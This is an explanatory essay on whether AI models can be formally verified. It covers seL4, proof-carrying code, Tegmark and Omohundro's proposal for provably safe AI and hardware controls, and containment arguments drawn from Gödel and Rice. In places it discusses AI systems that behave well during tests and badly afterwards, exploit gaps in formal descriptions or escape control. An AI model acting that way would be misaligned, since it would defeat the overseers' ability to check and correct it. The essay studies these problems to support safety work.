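# Can the behaviour of a large AI model be formally verified?

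## What a formal proof about a program is

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system meets a precisely stated requirement on every input the requirement covers. Computer scientists have done this for operating-system kernels, compilers and parts of processors, usually slowly and at great expense. Some AI researchers want the same assurance for powerful AI. They propose that nobody should trust such a system until a small, simple program has confirmed a proof that it is safe. The proposal builds on proof-carrying code, which is software delivered with a machine-checkable proof that it meets a specification. Critics answer that nobody can produce such a proof for a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Much of the disagreement is about what exactly the proof would establish.

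### Specification and proof

A specification is the requirement that the proof has to establish, written in a formal language. In formal verification, "correct" means only that the program meets its specification. Computer Things' *Three ways formally verified code can go wrong in practice* (2025) gives the example of a function called "inc" that should add one to a whole number but subtracts one instead. The function still counts as correct, because its only specification is that it takes a whole number and returns a whole number.

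Take a function that clamps a 64-bit whole number to the range 0 to 100, as a program might do with a volume setting:

$$\text{clamp}(x)=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if } x<0\\ 100 & \text{if } x>100\\ x & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Suppose the specification is that, for every 64-bit number $x$, the result is between 0 and 100, and equals $x$ if $x$ is already in that range. The proof has three cases.

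- If $x<0$, the function returns 0, which lies in the range. The second requirement concerns only numbers already in the range, so it holds too.
- If $x>100$, the function returns 100, and the same reasoning applies.
- Otherwise $x$ lies between 0 and 100 and the function returns $x$ itself, which satisfies both requirements.

Every number falls under one of these cases, so the proof is complete. To establish the same thing by testing, someone would have to run the function on all $2^{64}$ inputs, about 18 billion billion of them. At a billion tests a second that takes roughly 585 years. Testing a sample is cheaper but can miss a great deal. Suppose a saboteur adds a line that returns 101 for one particular input. A billion random tests would hit that input with a probability of about one in 18 billion, whereas the proof breaks immediately, because there is now a fourth case and the result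 in it lies outside the range. Donaldson (2026), in *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back*, repeats Edsger Dijkstra's old remark that testing can show that a program has bugs but never that it has none. (Strictly speaking, all $2^{64}$ tests would show it. Nobody is going to run them.)

The specification above requires only that out-of-range numbers end up somewhere in the range, so a function that turns −3 into 100 satisfies it. Anyone who wants to rule out that function has to add another requirement, and the proof checker will not flag an error if the requirement is missing.

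### Finding a proof and checking one

A formal proof is a finite list of statements, each of which is either an axiom or follows from earlier statements by a fixed rule. A proof checker is a small program that tests whether each step in a proof follows the rules. It does not search for proofs, so its work grows with the length of the list and takes no ingenuity. Finding a proof is much harder, because many next steps are possible at every point and the intermediate claims a proof needs often appear nowhere in the statement to prove. Donaldson, who worked mainly on formal methods for twelve years, writes that one never knows how close the end is, because a minor lemma may turn out to need extra machinery, which then has to be carried through every theorem that depends on that lemma.

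Pierre de Fermat wrote down his Last Theorem around 1637, and Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* recounts that checking the 129-page proof took months, and that a reviewer's question exposed a critical gap in the 1993 version. Mathematicians leave out steps that seem obvious, and a human referee has to fill them in. A proof checker needs every step written out, which makes formal proofs enormous but lets a program check them mechanically. Anthropic's model Claude wrote the first complete formal proof of the theorem in August 2026. According to the company's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, it runs to about 13 million lines, too many for any referee to read. Lean, a proof assistant (a program for writing and checking formal proofs), checked all of it, and so did two external checkers.

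Other tools take a program and a specification and try to determine whether the program meets the specification, without being given a proof. Such a verifier is sound if it never approves a program that breaks the specification, and complete if it approves every program that meets it. Either property is trivial to get alone, since a tool can be sound by rejecting everything or complete by approving everything. Soundness is what matters for safety, and practical tools often sacrifice some completeness to get it.

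Suppose a tool records only the range of each quantity and analyses $x-x+50$ for $x$ between 0 and 100. The answer is always 50, but the tool doesn't record that both $x$'s are the same number, so it computes a range from −50 to 150 and cannot confirm that the result stays below 100. Its simplified description is an overapproximation, which includes everything the real system can do and possibly more. Donaldson notes that tools that work this way are sound but may report false alarms.

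### What still needs trust after the check

A proof checker may itself be wrong, so designers keep it small. Lean confines checking to a small kernel, and slides from Lean (2026) list several independent kernels, because a disagreement between two of them exposes bugs that neither would catch alone. But in the summer of 2026, Ramana Kumar produced a formal "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about whole numbers, and Lean's kernel accepted it. A release note from Lean (2026) acknowledged that a malicious program could make the kernel accept a proof of any theorem. *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug 14576* explains that the disproof also passed a week-old version of nanoda, the main external checker, because of a second, unrelated bug. Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* says that Isabelle and many other proof assistants have also had soundness bugs.

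This flaw posed little risk to honest users, because exploiting it required bypassing Lean's normal front end and sending a declaration directly to the kernel. The risk is greater when the proof's author might be trying to fool the checker.

Practitioners worry least about the axioms. The formal proof of Fermat's theorem uses only Lean's three standard axioms, and if those contradicted each other, much of mathematics would fail too. Specifications cause far more trouble. Computer Things describes "leftpad", a function that pads text to a given width, for which programmers have submitted many proofs of correctness. The proofs concern the number of characters in the text, which differs from the width on the screen for some Unicode symbols, so the "correct" programs misalign text containing those symbols. Well-known proofs of binary search failed for a different reason. They assumed unlimited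 integers, but in many programming languages a large enough sum overflows.

A verified program can still fail in code that the proof does not cover. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (kirancodes.me) describes a test of lean-zip, a compression program with a machine-checked proof. An AI agent attacked it with 105 million randomised test runs and found no memory errors in the verified code. The agent did find one in Lean's runtime, the supporting software that every Lean program relies on, and a way to crash the part of lean-zip that reads archive files, which had not been verified.

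### What a proof by hand costs

The best-known proof about working software concerns seL4, an operating-system kernel (the part of an operating system with unlimited access to the hardware). Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009), in *seL4*, proved that the kernel's C code always behaves as an abstract specification allows, whatever user programs do, including malicious ones. The top layer of the proof is the abstract specification, which describes the effect of each request to the kernel. The middle layer is a more detailed specification that fixes the data structures, and the bottom layer is the C code. For each neighbouring pair, they proved that every step the lower layer can take matches a step the upper layer permits. Together, these two results link the C code to the abstract specification.

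The seL4 kernel has 8,700 lines of C and 600 of assembler. Its proof has 200,000 lines, written in the proof assistant Isabelle, or about 23 for each line of C. Designing and writing the kernel took 2.2 person-years. Proving it took about 20, of which 11 went into seL4 itself and the rest into tools and libraries. Klein and colleagues guessed that proving a similar kernel would take 6. Trustworthy Systems, the group behind the project, gives the total effort as about 25 person-years. It also says that the proof covers 7,500 of the lines of C and excludes the code that starts the machine.

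The effort did find bugs. Ordinary use had turned up 16 defects in the C code before the last stage of the proof got going in earnest, and the proof turned up another 144. It also has to continue for as long as the code changes. Adding a single feature to the kernel led to about a person-year of re-verification, Donaldson reports, and by the time of Andronick (2022), in *The seL4 Verification Journey*, the proofs had passed a million lines. Donaldson also cites an empirical study which suggests that the size of a proof grows with the square of the size of the statement. If that holds more widely, a specification ten times as long needs a proof a hundred times as long. (These are prices for human labour, and they are falling: *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)* (2026) describes a compiler proof that took about 96 hours with a language model,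 where human experts had spent several months on a comparable one.)

The maintainers of seL4 report no functional-correctness defect in the verified code since 2009, although small defects have appeared in every class of code that the proofs leave out. This is the project's own count, but outsiders got a similar result with CompCert, a verified C compiler. They ran six CPU-years of random tests on it and found none of the wrong-code errors that they found in every other compiler they tried.

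*What the Proofs Assume* gives a short, specific list of assumptions behind seL4's proofs, including the correctness of about 340 lines of assembly code in the Arm version, the management of memory caches, the start-up code, and the hardware. If a cosmic ray flips a bit in memory, the theorem no longer applies. Klein and colleagues also grant the cynic's point that the code may reproduce any mistakes in the specification, but they answer that the specification is shorter than the code and easier to reason about.

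### A language model as a program

A language model is also a program, and mathematically not an especially complicated one. It works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Its weights are a large collection of numbers, billions of them in a big model, that stay the same while it runs. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) sets out the skeleton that OPT, Llama, Qwen2.5 and similar models share. Write $x$ for the sequence of tokens so far and $\theta$ for the weights. Then

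$$h^{(0)}=\text{Embed}_\theta(x),\qquad h^{(\ell+1)}=\text{Block}^{(\ell)}_\theta\big(h^{(\ell)}\big),\qquad z=h^{(L)}W_{\text{out}}.$$

The first step turns each token into a list of numbers. Each of the $L$ blocks then transforms those lists by mixing information between positions in the text and processing each position separately. The last step produces a score $z_i$ for every token $i$ in the vocabulary. The formula $p_i=e^{z_i}/\sum_j e^{z_j}$ turns the scores for the final position into probabilities for the next token. The surrounding software draws one token at random according to those probabilities, appends it to the sequence and runs the computation again.

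The random draw limits what can be proved. An exponential is never zero, so in exact arithmetic every token has a positive probability at every step. No model of this kind that samples from the full list can therefore satisfy a specification that forbids it from ever outputting a certain sentence, however well it was trained. Either the specification has to set a limit on the sentence's probability, or the software has to discard unlikely tokens before the draw.

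When a model acts as an agent, ordinary software runs it inside another loop. The software scans the model's output for commands, runs them (for example, a web search or a change to a file), appends the results to the token sequence and calls the model again. The agent's behaviour therefore depends on the weights, this software, the tools, and whatever the tools interact with in the outside world.

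A language model still has a fixed description and a finite vocabulary, so theorems about it are true or false like any others. But a proof about a program like seL4 can draw on the programmers' reasons for writing the code as they did. The comparison with 100 in the clamp function is there because somebody wanted to rule out larger results, and the proof largely restates that reason. The seL4 team proved more than 150 invariants, facts that stay true throughout the kernel's operation, and many of them record why a designer thought a shortcut was safe. The team could also change the design when a proof got stuck, and often did. Nobody wrote a language model's weights for stated reasons. An automatic training procedure adjusted them in small steps until the model predicted text well and scored well on whatever else its makers rewarded, and no document explains why a given weight has its value.

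Unlike the model's weights, the software that runs the model is ordinary code written by people (or by AI systems following people's instructions). Donaldson has begun a project called Keystone that aims, among other things, to produce formally verified infrastructure for serving language models. Success would show that the infrastructure meets its specification, but it would not establish what the weights make the model do.

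### Tested, proved safe, or proved genuine

People call an AI system "verified" for at least three different reasons. The first is that the model passed tests, meaning it behaved acceptably on the inputs somebody tried. The second is that the model provably has some property, as the clamp function does, so the specification holds on every input it covers. The third is that a particular output came from a specific model. Cryptographers call the evidence for this a proof of inference.

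A company that sells access to a model could secretly run a cheaper one, or return an answer that the advertised model never computed. *NanoZK* (2026) observes that only contracts currently deter this. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) describes a scheme in which the provider publishes a commitment, a string that binds it to one set of weights without revealing them. With each answer, the provider sends a proof that the committed model produced that answer from the user's request. The user checks the proof against the commitment and learns nothing about the weights.

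*FlashProve-Next* (2026), a design for commercial services, fixes the weights at publication, before the random challenges for each proof are drawn, so a provider cannot choose weights to suit the challenges. Unlike a theorem about the clamp function, the guarantee from such schemes rests on the assumption that certain computations are too hard for a cheating provider. *NanoZK*, for example, assumes that discrete logarithms are hard to compute, which would not be true for a large quantum computer.

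A proof of inference does not show whether the output is safe. If the committed model writes a recipe for a nerve agent, the proof still passes. *zkLLMPoT* applies similar cryptography to testing, certifying how a committed model performed on an evaluation that an auditor chose. The auditor can then be confident that the provider did not invent the score or swap the model, but cannot be certain how the model behaves on inputs outside the evaluation.

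## The proposal that an AI should prove its safety to a simple checker

Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, and Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist, want proofs that an AI system is safe, which a proof of inference can't provide. In *Provably safe systems* (2023), they propose that computers should run powerful AI only if it comes with a proof that it meets human requirements. They call this the only path to controllable AGI (artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people can), a claim that is harder to defend than most of the plan.

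### How the scheme would work

Tegmark and Omohundro describe a path with three steps.

1. AI discovers useful algorithms and knowledge, typically by training a neural network.
2. AI rewrites what it has discovered as proof-carrying code.
3. A global industry standard requires chips and operating systems that run only code whose proof checks, with specifications that match the risk.

People keep control of the specification, and AI helps them spot missing requirements. AI may write the code and the proof, but not the proof checker.

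The plan relies on proofs being much easier to check than to find. Tegmark and Omohundro give the example of the verifier for Metamath, a minimal language for formal proofs. It is 300 lines of Python, runs in time proportional to the length of the proof, and can check any proof in ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory. People would therefore have to understand the specification and the checker, but not the AI, its code or its proof. They wouldn't need to trust the AI either, because an invalid proof fails the check whoever wrote it.

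AI would also have to find the proofs, and Tegmark and Omohundro expect it to do this by splitting them into shorter ones. If searching for a proof of length $2n$ means trying $2^{2n}$ candidates, then searching for two proofs of length $n$ means trying only $2^n+2^n$. For $n=50$, this reduces the number of candidates from about $10^{30}$ to about $2\times 10^{15}$. The reduction depends on guessing the right intermediate claim, but good programmers usually have an informal argument for why each part of their code works, and Tegmark and Omohundro thought that language models could supply similar arguments. Progress since then has supported this part of their forecast. In 2023 they could point to a system that proved 82.6% of Metamath's theorems, and three years later Claude wrote its formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

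The third step needs what Tegmark and Omohundro call provably compliant hardware, physical devices that check a formal rule before they act. The rule might require a valid cryptographic signature or a proof about the code. A graphics chip could need a steady supply of cryptographic tokens, which would let a regulator shut down an AI system by withholding them. A program could carry an expiry date. To resist physical attack, a device would erase its keys when it sensed tampering. Tegmark and Omohundro would protect nuclear weapons and biohazard laboratories first, then the chips that run AGI and the factories that make those chips. They compare the arrangement to drug approval, except that the hardware would enforce the rules.

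The proposal is hard to apply to training. Training a network means running it an enormous number of times before anyone has extracted a program from it, on the same chips that are supposed to refuse unproved code. One possible fix is to prove something about the training software instead, for instance that nothing leaves the machine except the finished weights. The phrase "risk-commensurate specifications" allows for this. But such a proof covers only the software around the network, which could still have learned anything.

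### Necula's packet filters and Omohundro's scaffolding

Proof-carrying code began as a way to protect operating systems from other people's programs. Necula and Lee described a working version in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking* (1996), two years before the George Necula thesis that Tegmark and Omohundro credit. Applications sometimes run faster if they can install code inside the kernel, where a single bad memory access could crash the machine. Under Necula and Lee's scheme, the kernel publishes a safety policy, and whoever supplies the code must attach a proof that the code obeys it.

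In one of their examples, a kernel keeps a table in which each process has an entry made of a tag and a data word. The process may read both, but it may write to the data word only if the tag isn't zero. Write $a$ for the address of the tag, so that the data word is at $a+8$. The kernel works backwards through the submitted code, instruction by instruction, and derives a formula that must hold if every memory access is to be safe. For a short program that adds one to the data word, the formula is essentially

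$$\text{Pre}(a)\Rightarrow \text{read}(a)\wedge\text{read}(a+8)\wedge\big(\text{tag}(a)\neq 0\Rightarrow\text{write}(a+8)\big),$$

where $\text{Pre}(a)$ is what the kernel promises about the entry when it calls the code. The checker then tests whether the attached proof really proves this formula, which takes 1.4 milliseconds. If somebody tampers with the code, the kernel will normally derive a different formula and the old proof won't fit. Tampering can slip through only when the altered code is still safe.

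Necula and Lee tried this on four packet filters, small routines that decide which network traffic a program receives. Their checker was about five pages of C code and took 1 to 3 milliseconds per filter. Once checked, the filters ran about ten times faster than standard interpreted ones because they needed no safety checks while running. The demonstration was convincing, but the filters were very small. They had between 8 and 47 instructions and no loops, and they mainly had to stay within their own memory. For another routine, which did have a loop, Necula and Lee had to write the loop's invariant by hand. Tegmark and Omohundro want the same technique to guarantee that an AGI "never lies, never escapes and never invents bioweapons".

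The early work also shows that a small checker is only part of what people have to trust. The kernel's designers must get the policy right, as well as the rules of reasoning and the program that turns code into formulas. *Proof-Carrying Code*, a later textbook chapter by Necula, mentions about 150 proof rules for Java's type system alone. It also describes a variant that shrinks the verifier to a minimum but requires longer proofs from the code's supplier. Metamath's 300 lines confirm that one string of symbols follows from others. They contain no description of a graphics chip or a programming language, so somebody has to write one and make sure that the theorem concerns the code that will run. People must also trust the Python interpreter, which isn't part of the 300 lines. The false "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture got past Lean's kernel, so the claim that even the most powerful AGI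 cannot fake a proof holds for the logic but not necessarily for the software that implements it.

Omohundro had applied formal methods to AI a decade earlier. In *Autonomous Technology and the Greater Human Good* (2013), he argued that sufficiently rational systems will tend to protect themselves and acquire resources unless their designers take great care. An excerpt that he published as *We can build safe systems using mathematical proof* (2013) lists constraints that early systems might provably obey: they run only on specified hardware, use only specified resources, shut down reliably under specified conditions, and limit their own self-improvement. As in later work, the excerpt relies on a proof checker, which is short enough that people can write and inspect one directly for any machine, and then trust it to check much more complicated proofs.

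A companion excerpt, *The Safe-AI Scaffolding Strategy is a positive way forward* (2013), proposes a sequence of provably safe systems, each of which helps construct the safety proofs for a more powerful successor. Omohundro compares these systems to the wooden form that holds up a stone arch until the arch can stand by itself. He was writing before large language models existed, about autonomous systems that would be designed to make such proofs possible.

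### Network, program or action

"Provably safe AI" can mean a proof about any of three objects, and critics and supporters often mean different ones. For a drone that must stay out of a no-fly zone, let $S(x,a)$ be the claim that performing manoeuvre $a$ in situation $x$ keeps the drone out.

| What the proof is about | What it establishes |
|---|---|
| The trained network $N$ | $\forall x\; S(x,N(x))$: whatever the situation, the network picks a safe manoeuvre |
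| A program $P$ extracted from the network | $\forall x\; S(x,P(x))$: the same for the program, which flies the drone in the network's place |
| One proposed action $a_0$ | $S(x_0,a_0)$: this manoeuvre is safe in this situation |

A proof about the network has to deal with billions of weights that nobody chose for stated reasons. If a program is extracted from the network, the proof only has to cover the program. If the extraction is unfaithful, the program may be less useful and the drone may fly badly, but a program that provably satisfies $S$ still keeps the drone out of the zone. A proof about a single action requires the least, because nobody has to understand the network. A gatekeeper, a component that lets an action through only if it passes a check, examines one manoeuvre at a time and needs a new proof for each.

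Tegmark and Omohundro mostly have the extracted program in mind. They hold what they call a controversial view, that powerful deployed systems will generally not be neural networks, because the insides of language models look "far too messy to lend themselves to easy formal verification". They thus concede the point that critics stress most. Tegmark and Omohundro also want inscrutable systems to supply safety proofs for the actions they recommend, which is the gatekeeper version. This fits poorly with their summary, in which the only AGI that anyone ever deploys consists of proof-carrying code.

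Omohundro has since leaned towards the gatekeeper. In the discussion under *Provably Safe AI: Worldview and Projects* (Goldhaber and Omohundro, 2024), he wrote that trying to bound the behaviour of transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, may not be fruitful. He proposed that the AI should instead produce a program, a control policy or a simple network for the task, together with a proof. If it can't do that, he wrote, "it has no business taking actions in a dangerous setting". He later agreed with a critic that verifying transformers directly is unlikely to be practical.

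Tegmark has continued to favour extracting algorithms from trained networks. Tegmark (2023), in the December talk *Provably Safe AI*, imagined an "AI neuroscientist" that studies a trained network and rewrites what it has learned as checkable code, and he showed this working in a toy case, binary addition. He also suggested that most of a language model's parameters store facts, so researchers could separate out a much smaller part containing the algorithms and prove things about that part. Tegmark (2025), in a second talk also titled *Provably Safe AI*, asked the audience to drop the idea of deploying the most powerful networks at all. He said that if the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio invented an algorithm for flying a rocket to the space station, people would ask him to write it down and then verify it, rather than put him in the cockpit.

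Tegmark conjectures that more intelligent systems can write down a larger share of their knowledge as code, since cats can't code at all and people can code a modest fraction of what they know. This is a worry in the 2023 paper, because if a system has to reach AGI level before it can turn its own knowledge into code, the method becomes available only after somebody has built the AGI it was meant to make safe. The paper proposes getting around this by having a second AI extract the knowledge. The abstract of Tegmark (2026), a September 2026 talk titled *Neural network interpretability*, still describes self-export into verified code as the "ultimate interpretability challenge".

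Tegmark and Omohundro expect no loss of performance. They argue that networks learn well because small changes to the weights produce small, measurable changes in the error, which the training procedure uses to improve the network. Once trained, a network is just one of many ways to organise a large parallel computation. This is true, but it doesn't show that a program that can be proved safe would perform as well. Copying a network's arithmetic into ordinary code preserves its performance, but the copy is exactly as messy as the original. The plan needs a different program that does the same job and has enough structure for a proof. Such programs exist for addition, but nobody knows whether one exists for holding a conversation. A commenter on Goldhaber and Omohundro's post thought that requiring proofs in every potentially dangerous application was almost certain to be "cripplingly uncompetitive".

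### The argument from Gödel's completeness theorem

Tegmark and Omohundro also have an argument that humanity has no choice in the matter. It goes roughly as follows.

1. By Gödel's completeness theorem, any statement that is true in all models has a proof.
2. Even the largest computers have only finitely many states.
3. So if a safety property has no proof, there must be a way to violate it.
4. A sufficiently powerful AGI may well find that way, and if it is malicious, or a malicious person controls it, it will exploit the flaw.
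5. So humanity needs technology for which a safety proof exists.

The first premise is a theorem in which "model" has a technical meaning unrelated to language models. A model of some axioms is any mathematical structure in which the axioms hold, and a single set of axioms can have many models. Suppose the axioms describe a counter that goes up by one at each step while it is below 100 and otherwise stays where it is, but don't specify where it starts. The counter never exceeds 100 in a model where it starts at 0, but it is already above 100 in a model where it starts at 200. It is therefore impossible to prove from these axioms that the counter stays at or below 100, even if the actual counter starts at 0 and so will never exceed that limit.

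The remedy is to add the starting value to the axioms, and this is where finiteness comes in. If the axioms describe a finite machine completely, with every state, every possible next state and every starting state, then all their models are copies of one another. Whatever is true of this machine is then true in all models, so it has a proof. One can see this without Gödel. Let $R_0$ be the set of starting states, and let

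$$R_{k+1}=R_k\cup\{\text{states the machine can enter next from a state in }R_k\},$$

allowing for every possible input. Since there are finitely many states, the sets stop growing at some point. If the final set $R$ contains an unsafe state, then tracing back how it got there gives a violation. If it doesn't, $R$ itself is the proof. A checker only has to confirm that the list includes the starting states, that no step leads out of it, and that nothing on it is unsafe.

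So the third step of the argument is correct for a finite machine with a complete description. It would fail if the machine had unlimited memory. For example, a program on such a machine could search for a contradiction in ZFC and wipe a disk if it found one. If ZFC is consistent, the disk is safe forever, but by Gödel's incompleteness theorem ZFC can't prove that. A real computer would eventually run out of memory, which makes the question finite.

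### What follows when nobody has a proof

The list $R$ can be extremely long. One kilobyte of memory has $2^{8192}$ possible states, or about $10^{2466}$, while the observable universe contains about $10^{80}$ atoms. A checker that runs in time proportional to the length of the proof is no help if the proof is too long to write down.

Many systems have far shorter proofs. The proof about the clamp function needed three cases for $2^{64}$ inputs. But the completeness theorem guarantees only that a proof exists, with no limit on its length. Necula and Lee warned that safety proofs can in principle grow exponentially with the size of the program, although theirs stayed small. It is also doubtful that every safe finite system has a short proof. If each had a proof of length at most polynomial in the length of the system's description, the complexity classes NP and PSPACE would be equal, and most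 computer scientists believe that they aren't.

In practice, a chip can only check whether code came with a proof, not whether a proof exists. A program may come without one because it is dangerous, because its shortest proof is too long to store, because the axioms leave out some fact about the machine, or because the search ran out of time. Fermat's Last Theorem went unproved for about 350 years, although it has no counterexample. Refusing to run unproved code can still be a good policy, but the chip would be, in the terms used earlier, sound and far from complete.

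The inference that an attacker will find any violation that exists is also weaker than it looks. If a device obeys only commands signed with a secret 256-bit key, the claim that nobody without the key can command it is, strictly speaking, false, because an attacker might guess the key. But there are about $10^{77}$ possible keys, so no attacker will realistically succeed by guessing, however intelligent. Cryptography in general relies on such violations being too hard to find in time, and in most cases on the unproved assumption that no shortcut exists. The provable contracts in Tegmark and Omohundro's own plan use signatures and secret keys, so the plan depends on a kind of security that their argument would rule out.

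A more modest version of the argument doesn't need Gödel. Unverified complex software usually contains exploitable mistakes, and stronger attackers will find more of them. The history of seL4 supports this, because the proof exposed far more defects in the C code than ordinary use had. That is a good reason to verify much more software than people do now. It supports the claim that complicated systems under attack are "very likely unsafe", which is also how Tegmark and Omohundro put it in their introduction, but not the stronger claim that they "must be violable".

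Gödel's theorem relates axioms to mathematical structures, so whether a physical chip behaves as the axioms describe is a question for physicists and engineers. In the usual formal description of computer memory, a cell keeps its value until a program writes to it. Omohundro himself brings up Rowhammer, an attack in which certain patterns of memory access flip bits in neighbouring rows of a real chip. A theorem about the idealised memory remains true during such an attack but doesn't stop the attacker. Omohundro proposes modelling the chip's electromagnetic and material physics too. But Tegmark and Omohundro say that bounding the errors from treating a physical system as a computation is an open problem.

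Omohundro was more cautious in 2013. He wrote in *We can build safe systems using mathematical proof* that designers can constrain purely digital systems precisely but physical ones only probabilistically, so the best they can hope for is a strict limit on the probability of a bad outcome. He also warned that a system with a motive to break its constraints would seek out the states in which the formal description is wrong. In a December 2023 talk, by contrast, Tegmark's goal was to make harm "impossible according to the laws of physics". Even a perfect proof of that kind would depend on having the right laws. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel, quoted in *On Controllability of AI* (2020), points out that such a proof might become irrelevant the next time physicists revise them.

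### Is it the only path?

In their abstract, Tegmark and Omohundro argue that this is the only path that *guarantees* safe, controlled AGI, which is nearly true by definition if a guarantee means a mathematical proof. Later in the paper, they make the much stronger claim that it is likely the only way to avoid existential risk. The completeness theorem doesn't support this stronger claim, since an AI system without a proof might still be safe. They acknowledge the difference between a world that turns out to be safe and one in which people can be extremely confident that it is.

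Tegmark and Omohundro's best reason for insisting on proof is that other evidence can be faked. An AI cleverer than its testers might behave well during the tests and badly afterwards, but it couldn't make an invalid proof valid. This is an advantage over testing, but people would still have to judge whether the specification captures what they want and whether the factory built the chip according to its design. No proof checker can settle either question. The guarantee also covers only compliant hardware. A theorem can't add a proof checker to the graphics chips that companies and governments already own, so the plan needs a worldwide agreement to replace or control those chips. Tegmark and Omohundro do call for global standards, and they acknowledge that some components of their plan don't exist yet.

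Others who like the idea have made weaker claims for it. Bayesian Investor's *Provably Safe AI* (2023), a review of the paper, called it "a plausible strategy to help with AI safety". In 2024 a larger group published *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, a broader programme in which a gatekeeper checks an AI's plans against a mathematical description of the world. In a passage quoted in the discussion of Goldhaber and Omohundro's post, *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* concedes that the programme "may not be the only route to achieving such guarantees". The passage mentions the alternative of extracting understandable policies from black-box systems, which is roughly what Tegmark wants to do.

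Zac Hatfield-Dodds turned down an offer to co-author that paper. He supports the research, but he wrote that none of the proposed approaches guarantees safety, because safety depends on the whole social and technical setting. He would combine formal verification with experiments and "whatever actually works in practice". He also offered a bet on one of the projects that Goldhaber and Omohundro had suggested, a provably unpickable mechanical lock, which he called a compact test of the overall approach. He put up $10,000 against a supporter's $1,000. The supporter loses unless somebody produces a verified design and at least three working copies by the end of 2026, and experts then have another year to try to pick the lock. Some months into the bet, the supporter put the chance of meeting the deadline below 10%, because no relevant project had started.

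## Is it as hard as proving properties of arbitrary programs?

In the 1930s, Alan Turing proved that no method can determine what every program will do. His theorem doesn't rule out verifying a particular program, such as a language model. Some critics mistakenly conclude from it that proofs of AI safety are impossible in principle, and that no amount of time or money could make a plan like Tegmark and Omohundro's work, though a more modest objection is still valid.

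### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

A yes-or-no question is decidable if some algorithm answers it correctly in finite time in every case. The halting problem is to decide whether a given program $P$ ever stops when run on a given input $w$. Turing proved that this is undecidable for programs with no limit on time or memory.

Suppose somebody had a program $H$ that always answered correctly. They could then write another program, $G$, which takes the code of any program $P$, uses $H$ to find out whether $P$ stops when it runs on its own code, and does the opposite:

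$$G(P)=\begin{cases}\text{run forever} & \text{if } H(P,P)=\text{“stops”}\\ \text{stop} & \text{if } H(P,P)=\text{“runs forever”}\end{cases}$$

When $G$ is given its own code as input, it runs forever if $H$ predicts that it stops, and it stops if $H$ predicts that it runs forever. Either way $H$ is wrong, so no such $H$ exists.

Henry Gordon Rice generalised this in 1953. Write $\varphi_P$ for the function that program $P$ computes, which is undefined on any input where $P$ never stops. Let $S$ be a set of such computable functions that contains at least one of them but not all. Rice's theorem states that no algorithm can determine, for every program $P$, whether $\varphi_P$ belongs to $S$. The theorem covers what programs compute, not how they are written. For example, an algorithm can determine whether a machine's description has at most 100 states by counting them (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026,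 *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*).

To apply this to AI, fix a forbidden string, say a recipe for a nerve agent. Take any program $P$ and input $w$, and build a system $A$ that treats every prompt in the same way:

1. It runs $P$ on $w$ without displaying anything.
2. If $P$ stops, it prints the forbidden string.

If $P$ runs forever, $A$ never reaches the second step, so $A$ emits the string exactly when $P$ stops on $w$. Building $A$ takes a few lines of code, and the builder doesn't need to know whether $P$ stops. Suppose a universal test could correctly determine, for any system, whether it never emits the string. Anyone could then solve the halting problem by wrapping $P$ in this way and testing $A$. Since the halting problem is unsolvable, there is no universal test.

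If $A$ emits the string, running it for long enough will show this. Pérez-Acle (2026), in the unreviewed preprint *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, stresses that no similar check works for all safe systems. Suppose every safe system had a finite certificate, such as a formal proof, that a program could check. Then one could run $A$ while trying every possible certificate in turn. Eventually either $A$ would emit the string or a valid certificate would turn up, and this would solve the halting problem. Therefore, in any sound proof system, including proof-carrying code, some safe programs have no proof.

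### Alfonseca and colleagues on containment

*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) applies the reduction to a hypothetical AI far more capable than any human. To make containment easier, the paper assumes that harm has already been defined precisely. Containment then requires a function $\text{Harm}(R,D)$ that determines whether program $R$ will harm people when it runs on input $D$, which may describe the entire state of the world. The paper considers a program that first runs an arbitrary Turing machine (a simple mathematical model of a computer with unlimited memory) and then carries out a harmful action. This program harms people if and only if the Turing machine stops, so no algorithm computes $\text{Harm}$ correctly in every case.

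That result is about all programs. To apply it to a superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligence must be able to simulate any Turing machine, and that harming people is among the operations it can carry out. They conclude that no algorithm solves the containment problem. Their paper is peer-reviewed and the reduction is correct, but it depends on the machine running whatever program its input contains. If some of those programs harm people, the machine is unsafe on some inputs, and we can know that without an algorithm. It remains undecidable which inputs are harmful. If the machine can run any program but doesn't run every program it receives, the reduction fails.

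Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge that formal verification works for restricted classes of programs, but argue that such restrictions are useless here because people will write superintelligent machines in Turing-complete languages (languages that can express any computation) and connect them to powerful sensors. But C is also Turing-complete, and the seL4 team verified a kernel written in it. Although the choice of language determines which programs people can write, it doesn't determine how hard a particular program is to verify.

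They also allow for approximate solutions, which would at best have a small but positive error rate. A sound verifier errs only by rejecting safe programs, so this error rate is less serious than it sounds.

### From all programs to one program

In its *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (February 2021), the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at the University of Cambridge argued mainly that engineers need to verify only particular programs, not arbitrary ones. Pythagoras' theorem has a proof even though no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement. Likewise, a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then finishes is perfectly predictable.

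Whether a single model meets a single specification is always decidable. The right answer is either yes or no, so one of two trivial programs, one that always prints "yes" and one that always prints "no", answers the question correctly, though this doesn't tell anyone which one it is. Rice's theorem therefore doesn't rule out a proof that a particular safe model is safe, but it doesn't guarantee that such a proof exists or that anyone will find it.

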